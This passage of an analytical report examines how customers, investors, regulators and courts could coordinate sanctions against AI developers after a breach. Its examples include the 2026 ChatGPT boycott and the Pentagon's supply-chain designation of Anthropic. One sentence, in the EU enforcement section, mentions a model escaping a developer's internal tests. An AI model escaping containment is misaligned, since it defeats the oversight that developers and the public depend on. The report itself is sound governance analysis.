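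In one of the games run by Crawford and colleagues, two players each named a Chicago skyscraper and won money if they named the same one. When a match paid both players $100, 90% of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower, the obvious choice, so a random pair would match 82% of the time. The researchers then changed the prizes so that one player got $101 and the other $100, and the building they matched on determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60% of 99 subjects now chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, a random pair would match little more than half the time, barely more often than if both had tossed a coin.

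It makes no sense to risk $100 for one more dollar. The extra dollar probably causes trouble because it makes each player wonder whether the other will choose the better-paid building and whether the other expects the same of them. The instructions for this game in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* ask students to imagine that they have a partner, so people with real money at stake might do better.

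This result concerns a choice between two ways of coordinating, so it applies most directly to choosing a rule. Suppose customers prefer to define a safety breach mainly by leaked data, and investors prefer to define it mainly by concealed risks. Both groups might gladly accept either definition if they knew the other would use it, but the experiment suggests that even a slight preference could lead them to follow different ones. Publishing several rules and letting a favourite emerge is therefore a bad idea.

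### What each group has at stake

The parties around an AI developer differ by far more than a dollar in a hundred, including within each of the three broad groups:

| Party | What it loses from a breach | What it loses by withdrawing | What the developer can offer it to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | Confidential data, working time, their own clients' trust | The cost of rewriting and retesting software | Credits, lower prices, reserved capacity |
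| Consumers | Privacy, money or health, depending on the failure | Convenience | Free months, new features |
| Existing shareholders | Part of the value of their shares | Later gains, and more of the value if they sell late | A buyback, the prospect of faster growth |
| Prospective investors | Nothing yet | The chance to invest | A lower share price, better terms |
| Safety regulators | Public safety and their own credibility | Time in court, the developer's voluntary cooperation | Early access to models, promises of reform |
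| Governments that want a national champion | Security, and prestige if the failure is public | A lead over other countries, jobs, a tool for their own agencies | Data centres, priority access |

Consumers can leave easily, but none of them has any effect alone. Large business customers have much more effect but find it much harder to leave. A developer can also negotiate with them individually, since it can write a special contract for a bank but not for each consumer subscriber.

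Such an offer can cost the developer much less than the sanction is worth to the customer. A customer that would gain 5 if a sanction succeeded and lose 4 by leaving has a tipping belief of 0.8. A credit of 1.5, payable only if it stays, raises its cost of leaving to 5.5. That is more than it would gain from the sanction, so it will stay even if it is sure that everyone else will leave.

Cason and Mui mention similar tactics in other settings. A defendant facing several plaintiffs can make them different offers so that they settle for less than their combined claims are worth. Airlines have won concessions from particular unions in bankruptcy court, and some of the unions responded by forming a joint organization across occupations and carriers. Large AI customers might form a similar organization, within the limits of competition law.

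A breach gives existing shareholders and prospective investors nearly opposite interests, though both are often called "investors". A shareholder has already lost money from the fall in price and will lose more if an official body confirms that the event was a breach, so she would rather the matter were dropped. A fund that hasn't yet invested can wait for the facts, and confirmation of a breach lets it buy more cheaply. If it thinks the breach has cut the company's value from 100 to 80, it may be glad to invest at 70.

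Prospective investors do have one strong reason to act together. A developer with huge computing bills may fail if nobody else funds it, and then even a cheap share is worthless. So each investor may be willing to invest only if the others are. A clear public signal could therefore affect this group more than any other, even though the breach has cost it nothing.

A single government may have conflicting aims. Its safety regulator may want to suspend a model while its economics ministry is trying to attract a new data centre from the developer and its army is using the product. The ministers who oversee all three bodies can discourage the regulator without issuing a formal order. A country without a leading AI developer of its own gives up less by restricting a foreign one, but it may also control less of what that developer needs.

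### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the most important parties appear in several rows of the table. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion or more, an average of over $11 billion a year until April 2036. If Amazon cut off the supply after a breach, it would put that income at risk and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic.

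Google has invested in Anthropic, sells it computing, and competes with it through the Gemini models. If Anthropic's customers left, Google might gain as a competitor but would lose as an investor and supplier. Microsoft has likewise invested in OpenAI, and it sells OpenAI cloud services and uses its models in Microsoft products.

These ties make it hard to learn anything from what such a company does. If Amazon stays after a breach, a hospital that uses Claude can't tell whether Amazon's engineers investigated the breach and found it minor or whether Amazon has too much to lose by leaving. If Google left, people could attribute its departure to rivalry. Hadfield and Weingast wanted whoever applies the rule to have no interest in the outcome, but nearly all of the best-informed companies have one.

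When a company has several roles, such as investor and supplier, the developer also has more ways to reward its loyalty without anyone noticing. The developer could sign a larger computing contract with a supplier that is thinking of selling its stake, and this would look like ordinary business. Company filings that list investments and commercial contracts together help, because other parties can at least see who has reasons to keep supporting the developer.

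A company that supplies a developer with both capital and computing can withdraw both in a single decision, without wondering whether a separate investor will follow. If it concluded that the developer had become too dangerous to support, its withdrawal could do the developer more damage than the loss of many customers. But the company would also lose more than those customers would, so the rule for withdrawing support would need to closely match its own standard for when a developer is too dangerous.

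### Whose agreement the rule needs

As Hadfield and Weingast pointed out, a rule only has to suit the parties whose withdrawal is essential. Which parties are essential depends on how strong the developer is.

Suppose that large customers provide 40% of the support a developer needs, new investors 35%, regulators 15% and consumers 10%, and that the developer gives in if it loses at least 70%. Large customers and investors can force it to give in by withdrawing together, since they provide 75%. Without large customers, the other groups can withdraw only 60%, and without investors, only 65%. Both groups are therefore pivotal, while regulators and consumers make no difference. A rule that large customers and investors like will work even if it ignores consumers, but the developer can defeat the sanction by winning over either large customers or investors.

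Now suppose the developer is short of cash and would give in after losing 55%. Large customers and regulators can impose that loss together. If the large customers stay loyal, investors, regulators and consumers can still impose it, because their combined share is 60%. No group is indispensable any more, and the developer has to keep at least two of the four on its side to avoid giving in. Consumers matter for the first time, because investors and regulators would need them if the large customers had been bought off.

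This makes divide and conquer harder, but it brings back free riding. If all four groups are expected to leave, any one of them can stay and rely on the others to leave. Large customers and regulators acting on their own would supply exactly 55%, so the sanction would fail if either group stayed. A sanction is therefore most resistant to free riding when every member is needed, but the developer then needs to buy off only one of them.

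Real support doesn't add up as neatly as these percentages. A regulator can stop a product by itself if the product needs its permission, and a government can replace lost revenue by giving the developer a contract. So a group that provides little revenue, or one outside the original dispute, may decide the outcome.

Parties that a rule leaves out can still benefit from it by accident. If a bank insists on a rule against leaking data, the developer will probably fix the leak for subscribers too. But the excluded parties get no protection against harms that the pivotal parties don't share, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to teenagers. The laboratory results suggest that protesting won't help them much unless somebody with more influence joins in. They would have to rely on a regulator with a legal duty to protect them, and that regulator would have to be strong enough to act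 or pivotal to a larger sanction.

### One rule, different reasons

Defenders of a public rule can accept most of this and still reply that the groups need to agree only on whether a breach occurred, even if they care about it for different reasons. Suppose a rule defines a breach as a developer's AI agent entering another organization's computer systems without permission. A bank may support this rule because it fears for its own systems, an investor because of possible lawsuits, and a regulator because of the risk to hospitals and power stations. Even a government that backs a leading domestic developer may want to protect its own agencies' networks.

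Exchange can achieve the same thing. Suppose customers care only about leaked data, investors only about concealed risks, and regulators only about harm to outsiders. A rule that covers only leaks has a convergence of 1 for customers and 0 for the other two groups. A rule that covers 60% of what each group objects to has a convergence of 0.6 for all three. With the stakes that Hadfield and Weingast's buyers faced in the earlier example, a follower needs a convergence of only 0.17, and 0.6 is enough for a party to start a boycott if it is at least 58% sure that another will join.

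Each group would sometimes have to withdraw support over a breach that didn't harm it. Weingast's strategy of resisting every transgression likewise requires a favoured group to accept a loss now because it expects to need help later. This bargain is believable between a bank and an insurer that use the same model, since the next leak could harm either of them. It is less believable between a subscriber and a pension fund, because the fund may never need anything from the subscriber.

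Some groups may gain from the breach. A developer that skips months of testing to beat a foreign rival may be doing what its government and shareholders want, and better wording of the rule won't give them a reason to enforce it. Courts can sometimes give shareholders a reason by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. Contracts that commit the parties in advance might also keep a group from changing sides when the developer makes it an offer. Otherwise, the rule can work only if the remaining parties are strong enough to enforce it without the group that gains, and a government that wants a national champion may be the hardest to do without.

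## The case for letting each group judge for itself

Customers and investors can withdraw support without waiting for each other or for a government that wants a national champion. On one view, they don't need a shared rule either, because each can reassess a developer by its own standard whenever news arrives, and the first to leave make it easier for others to follow.

When each group judges for itself, nobody has to set up an institution to define a breach, or keep that institution honest. A hospital can leave over patient data and a fund over concealed risks, and the developer loses both. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, a customer that relies on its own judgment has a convergence of 1, because it never has to act on somebody else's definition of a breach. In their model, whoever starts a boycott has to guess whether anyone will join, but much of that difficulty disappears if the parties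 can act one at a time and see what the others do.

### How one departure leads to the next

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this could happen. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, because only then do the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

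In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

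Unlike a tipping belief, which is a prediction about what others will do, a threshold is based on what they have already done, so a customer who can count departures doesn't need common knowledge or a theory of what other customers are thinking.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. If a share *r* has joined so far, the share taking part in the next round is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people join, but just above that figure nearly everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the wider spread includes more people with low thresholds, who will join early. If everyone's threshold were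 25, nobody would join. Differences between customers can therefore help a withdrawal spread, so they look less harmful here than in Weingast's game.

A developer could exploit the same sensitivity to stop the cascade of 100 people. It would only have to raise one threshold from 1 to 2, perhaps by offering a credit to the customer who would have left second. This would cost very little if the developer could identify that customer. Conversely, if something lowered every threshold in the stalled crowd by one, the two people with threshold 2 would follow the instigator and the rest would follow them. A public rule might have this effect by making each customer slightly more confident that leaving was justified, so someone who believes in cascades could still have a reason to support such a rule.

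Luck also affects how many people act. Suppose 1% of a city's population has each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to act first, and a further 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to be second. So more than half of the crowds do almost nothing, even though all the crowds come from the same population. Two AI developers with similar customers could likewise commit the same breach and suffer very different losses.

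Macy and Evtushenko (2020) argue in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that this fragility comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, each person sometimes joins too early, holds back or drops out. An average error rate of about 3% removed most of the unpredictability. Random early movers could fill a gap in the chain or start a cascade in a group with no instigator. The effect was stronger in larger groups. A million subscribers will probably include some who leave for unrelated reasons at a useful moment. The ten largest corporate customers may not, and they are more likely to be pivotal.

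A cascade also requires customers to see others leave. Companies seldom announce that they have moved work from one model to another, so a bank could be the fortieth to leave and believe it was the first. The bank may also give more weight to departures by other banks. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. If 15 of the 20 people he knows have joined, and he counts each acquaintance twice, he sees the proportion as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But acquaintances who stay out also count double, and in Granovetter's simulations the cascade of 100 usually collapsed to a single rioter once such ties were added.

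Free riders prefer to stay however many other customers have left, so a cascade of departures depends on customers who would lose something by staying. Staying could damage their reputation, or leave them without a reliable supplier if the developer runs short of money.

### What happens to companies that mislead investors

Supporters of independent judgment can point to the stock market, where investors reassess companies every day. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that faced US enforcement actions for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. They added up how far each company's shares fell, relative to the market, on the days when news of the misconduct came out.

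The average loss was 38% of the company's value. For a company worth $100 million, that is $38 million. Karpoff and colleagues attribute about $9 million of this to investors correcting the false figures and $3 million to expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining $25 million or so is lost reputation, meaning the profit a company loses because customers, suppliers and investors will deal with it only on worse terms. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational loss was more than seven times the total legal penalty.

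Most of the companies' shares fell sharply before any official finding:

| News | Announcements with price data | Average one-day change in share price, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| First public sign of trouble | 328 | −25.2% |
| Company discloses an inquiry or investigation | 230 | −14.4% |
| Authorities first disclose their action | 256 | −9.6% |
| Authorities disclose how the case was resolved | 194 | −4.9% |

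The first sign of trouble was often the company's own admission of an accounting irregularity, but it could also be an auditor's departure or unusual trading. Platinum Software's shares fell 64% when it announced that four senior officers were leaving and that it would have to restate its results. Shareholders evidently didn't need an official finding before they reacted. They also had a strong incentive to sell early, since anyone who waited for the authorities would have sold at a much lower price.

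Investors' reactions to corrected accounts are weaker evidence against a public rule. Companies' accounts have to follow published standards, so when a company announces that its past results were wrong, every investor knows it failed to meet them. The investors judged the news for themselves, but they already shared a definition of the offence. There is no equally settled test for whether an AI model has behaved dangerously.

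The sample also includes only companies that the authorities eventually pursued, not cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped, so the figures can't show how often investors punish a company over a false alarm. An AI developer's customers would often have to deal with possible false alarms, because early reports about what a model did may be wrong.

Karpoff and colleagues did not observe customers leaving either. They calculated the value of lost reputation by subtracting the other losses from the total, so their estimate reflects what investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to do. Those expectations may have been sound, since 34% of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the study period.

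### When the victims are outsiders

Companies that pollute seem to be punished much less severely. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluters' shares also fall, but by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain.

According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, the researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured the change in share prices over two days around the first press report. First reports of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69% on average. In the 148 cases with documented fines, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value but the share-price loss averaged only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement raises the portion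 of the loss due to reputation to about a fifth, but that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine was larger, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation on average, despite the growth of social media and of interest in ethical investing since 2000. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covers 73 events involving oil and electricity companies that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1970 and 1992. It found no significant market response overall, and its explanation is that markets punish companies only for harming customers or suppliers.

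That explanation fits the results for accounting fraud. A lender that finds out a company has lied to it will see lending to that company as riskier and charge more interest next time. A supplier may ask for payment in advance. Each protects itself and keeps the whole benefit, so neither has a reason to leave the job to others or wait for them to act. But people who live downstream from a polluting factory usually have no contract with it to cancel, and its customers get the same product as before. A customer who left for the residents' sake would bear all the trouble and expense of switching, while the residents got the benefit.

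Some AI failures could give customers their own reason to leave, while others might not. A developer that leaks its customers' documents can expect them to reconsider without any rule or campaign. If its model helps a stranger commit a crime, many business customers could reasonably take this as a sign that the model is unsafe for them too, because they rely on it in many ways that they can't check or write into a contract. Karpoff and colleagues found that reputational losses from financial misconduct were larger for companies that relied more on such unwritten promises. When a breach harms only the public, though, the evidence on pollution suggests that any fall in the share price will mostly reflect the expected fine. Investors who judge for themselves would then still depend on a regulator to give them a reason to care.

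### The campaign to sell South African shares

Some investors do withdraw support on behalf of outsiders. In the 1980s, opponents of apartheid urged universities, pension funds and others to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the decade.

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that the South Africa boycott had little discernible effect on the country's financial markets or on the banks and companies with operations there. The study looked for movements in share prices when legislatures or shareholders put pressure on companies and when companies announced that they were leaving South Africa. Part of it examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according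 to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

Teoh and colleagues attribute the South African boycott's small effect on share prices to how little business the companies did there. They also suggest that the boycott mainly transferred shares and operations to investors and countries that cared less about apartheid. Buyers who think a company's profits are unaffected need only a small discount to buy its shares. Even a refusal to buy an AI developer's new shares would fail if indifferent investors could supply all the money it needed.

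Investors in this campaign did have a clear standard available. *Financial Implications of South African Divestment* (Grossman and Sharpe, 1986) explains that they could sell only the shares of companies that failed to comply with the Sullivan Principles, a published code of conduct for businesses operating in South Africa. This excluded relatively few shares and barely affected a portfolio's risk and returns, whereas selling shares in every company with South African connections had more significant consequences for the investor. We can't tell from the share-price study whether the campaign helped to end apartheid by other means, such as by making the issue harder for politicians to ignore.

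### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, many consumers turned against OpenAI at almost the same time without any published test of what it had done wrong. They were reacting to a contract rather than a safety breach. Anthropic had asked for legal guarantees that the US military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which covered the use of OpenAI's tools in classified projects.

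A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to abandon ChatGPT. Mint, quoting the campaign's website, reports that the organisers hoped to "push OpenAI over the edge" and make other chief executives think twice about working with the Trump administration. They also wanted people to boycott Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. They suggested switching to open-source options, including Confer and Lumo, or corporate ones such as Gemini and Claude. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March.

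The organisers claimed more than 2.5 million participants. Mint describes them as people who had pledged to boycott ChatGPT, but according to KTVU the total included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. A figure like this can still persuade others to join. Someone willing to leave once a million others had left might have believed that a million already had, when the number who had cancelled could have been far smaller.

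App data give a better idea of what people did. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, uses estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before. From then until 3 March, the average daily uninstall rate was three times that of the previous 30 days. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday.

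Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. On 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took this as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic. Some were also paying, since Lee reports that Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by 28% and 25% on those two days. But the boycott can't account for all of Claude's success, because most of its climb from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first place on 28 February came before the final week.

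ChatGPT's user numbers changed much less than these figures might suggest. Daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were down only 2% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow very quickly without taking a noticeable share of ChatGPT's users.

Lee's data end on 3 March, only a few days after the announcement, so they show a burst of departures but not whether the loss lasted. Someone who deleted the app that weekend could have reinstalled it a month later, or kept using the website. Revenue is even harder to judge from uninstalls, because many of the people who left may never have paid.

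The announcement nevertheless worked well as a focal point. Everybody heard about it at once, and the App Store rankings let people see that others were switching. The organisers had recommended several alternatives, but the announcement pointed people towards Claude, whose developer had just refused the military's terms. Gemini's downloads also rose, by 9%. A small app like Claude can have a high growth rate without adding many downloads, but it also overtook ChatGPT's downloads, which suggests that a great many people had settled on the same replacement. They needed little or no advance agreement, much like Schelling's students who chose Grand Central Station.

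Consumers had an unusually easy task. OpenAI had announced the contract itself, so they didn't have to work out whether it was real, as they would with a disputed report of an AI failure. A user could delete the app in seconds just to express disapproval, whether or not anyone else did. A company with software built around ChatGPT would have had to weigh months of work to replace it against an uncertain effect on OpenAI. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming a larger customer.

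Without a rule, it was also unclear what OpenAI would have to do to win people back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract contained technical safeguards, and later conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A user who opposed any military work and one who disliked only the timing could have left on the same Saturday, but the apology might have satisfied only the second.

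## The case for an official finding first

When people abandoned ChatGPT in February 2026, nobody had the job of deciding what OpenAI had done wrong. Customers and investors could instead wait for a determination, in which a named body such as a regulator, court or appointed panel declares whether a breach has occurred.

A regulator may be able to demand records that customers will never see. Its finding gives everyone the same answer at the same time, and a manager who wants to drop a supplier can show it to her board. The main drawback is delay. Customers need time to switch anyway, but Karpoff and colleagues' figures suggest that shareholders who wait for the authorities tend to sell late.

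### A penalty and a signal

An official finding that a developer crossed the line may carry a penalty, such as a fine or a ban. It also makes the breach common knowledge, which can lead others to withdraw support. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) compares penalties and coordination in a model of how law restrains governments.

A ruler wants to do something illegal, such as attacking peaceful protesters, but needs soldiers and police to do it. They choose how much effort to put in, and the harder they all work, the longer he is likely to stay in power. If he loses power, a new government may prosecute or dismiss those who helped. A soldier therefore has little to fear from obeying if he expects the others to obey, but good reason to hold back if he expects them to hold back.

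In one numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal order. An illegal order has two stable outcomes under the same law and penalties. Either every official puts in an effort of 1.876 and each has about a 3% chance of punishment, or every official puts in 0.592 and each has about an 84% chance.

The ruler has to decide whether breaking the law is worth losing his officials' effort. To stay within the law, he will give up at most 0.124 of what he wants if officials work hard regardless, and as much as 1.408 if they withhold effort. Dragu and Polborn attribute 0.124 of this to the threat of punishment and the other 1.284, or 91%, to coordination among the officials. They chose the numbers to show that coordination can matter more, so the 91% isn't an estimate for any real country.

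An AI developer likewise relies on suppliers, lenders and large customers. A company that keeps supporting a developer after an official finding may face lawsuits or blame, though the risk is lower if the others stay too. This risk gives the company a reason to leave even if its departure wouldn't affect the developer, so a finding can reduce free riding as well as help companies coordinate. But this only works if staying is risky. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials who have no punishment to fear keep working at full effort.

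The model also shows that overlooking small breaches can encourage them. Suppose the legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler would most like to go to 3. If officials hesitate to carry out any illegal order, his payoff is 0.8 from obeying the law and 0.592 from doing what he likes, so he obeys. If they overlook anything up to 2, he goes to exactly 2 and gets 0.876. A developer whose customers overlook minor findings could similarly be expected to go as far as they will tolerate.

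Everyone in this model can see whether an order is illegal, so nobody has to make a finding. If AI breaches were that obvious, a public rule might be enough. The case for an official finding is strongest when the facts are hidden or disputed.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Courts are slow, but a lawsuit can inform customers and investors long before the judgment. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer took too little care. Her lawyers therefore have a reason to investigate its safety tests, internal debates and rejected precautions.

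The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after OpenAI's chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that the company rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Other customers can weigh both claims without waiting for a jury, although neither is a finding. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do, and evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls.

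How much information a lawsuit produces depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so plaintiffs have less reason to find out how careful it was. Ramakrishnan's own proposal would also reduce that incentive somewhat. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of negligence. He accepts the possible loss of information because he thinks it is unfair to make a deserving plaintiff pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate, since evidence of outrageous conduct tends to increase damages.

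A settlement can end a case before any court decides who was right, so a customer who has committed to waiting for a finding may never get one.

### Who can make a finding

The European Commission has the broadest powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

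A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If the finding also led customers who provide 10% of revenue to leave for a year, the developer would lose more than three times the fine in revenue. Restricting a model could cost the developer even more, because it would lose its European customers whether or not they wanted to leave.

It is less clear which events these powers cover. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies when a model escapes from a developer's internal tests. A Commission official argues that it can apply if the escape affects the EU market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).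 Unnamed sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* say formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might follow in December or January.

The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but it can't impose a penalty. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of some narrower rules, such as the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and members of the public can file complaints (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

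American states have much weaker penalties. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework or fails to report a serious incident. Anthropic's revenue reached that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois and other states, people harmed by a model can also ask a court to find its developer negligent.

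A $1 million penalty would have little effect on a company of Anthropic's size, so a Californian finding would matter almost entirely for how customers, investors and other regulators responded to it. They would need to know in advance which legal step counts as a finding. The attorney general's complaint is only an accusation, the court's ruling may come much later, and an appeal could reverse it.

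### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an official label that required other organizations to stop using its products. The label followed a dispute over terms of use, not a safety breach, but it shows how powerful such a label can be and how it can go wrong.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. After Anthropic insisted on its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that they would remove it from the federal supply chain. The President also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation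 Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | An adversary | Any person |
| **Who had to withdraw** | Military contractors, suppliers and partners, which had to cut commercial ties | The Pentagon, within 180 days, and contractors in their Pentagon work |
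| **Court and date** | District court in California, 27 August | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| **Ruling** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Pentagon held that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose and can't let a supplier decide which operations are acceptable. Its concern grew after an Anthropic executive raised questions about the use of Claude in an overseas mission. According to a passage of the appeal ruling in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, officials and a contractor feared that the software might stop working and endanger soldiers' lives.

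Anthropic says it was enforcing contractual limits on two unsafe uses, and that the government punished it for defending those limits in public. In California, Judge Rita Lin largely agreed and called the designation "illegal and baseless". Mondaq reports that she relied partly on an internal Pentagon memo that cited the company's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected this if officials had let it respond.

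The appeal judges applied FASCSA, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The law didn't require a bad motive. In its request for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic objects that this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration asked the court on 18 November to deny the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

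Contractors faced two rulings that appear to conflict. Asianet Newsable read the California injunction as ending the ban. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the injunction concerned the other law, and advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once. If two designations each had an independent 50% chance of surviving in court, there would be a 75% chance that at least one survived. A developer that answers to several authorities could face the same problem after a safety breach.

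The designation had little visible effect on supporters whom it didn't bind. Consumers flocked to Claude during the boycott of ChatGPT. Amazon, which also supplies the Pentagon, was still selling computing power to Anthropic when Anthropic applied for its listing. An order to cut all commercial ties might have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but Judge Lin had blocked that designation in March, within weeks of the announcement. The government could compel its own contractors to leave, but consumers who admired Anthropic's refusal didn't see it as a breach. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the label's convergence was near zero for those consumers.

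The Pentagon made the finding while it was Anthropic's customer and its opponent in the contract dispute, so it was far from the disinterested judge that Hadfield and Weingast wanted. Even if the appeal court's reading of the law is correct, a hospital or pension fund can't tell from the label whether Claude is unsafe or Anthropic merely offended the government. If officials use labels this way too often, people may ignore a later one about a real danger.

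The label was also bad for candour. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a group that supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats from frontier AI. Developers have a reason to give fewer warnings if those warnings are used against them.

### A panel instead of a government

Financial markets have a method for making findings without a government. A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a borrower defaults. Many buyers and sellers may hold swaps on the same borrower, so they need a single answer about whether it has defaulted. Since 2009, committees set up under the International Swaps and Derivatives Association have provided that answer.

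When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, each committee had ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investment firms as voting members. A market participant would submit a question, and at least twelve of the fifteen had to agree on the answer. If they couldn't, the question went to three outside reviewers. The committee published its members' votes.

On 1 March 2012, the committee for Europe decided unanimously that Greece had not yet triggered payment on default swaps. The European Central Bank had already swapped its Greek bonds for new ones that would be exempt from the coming losses, and critics complained that a default swap was worthless if it didn't pay out in such a case. Eight days later, Greece used legal clauses to impose losses on bondholders who had refused its offer. The committee met the same day and unanimously found that a credit event had occurred. Critics also objected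 that the banks on the committee could gain or lose money from its decisions.

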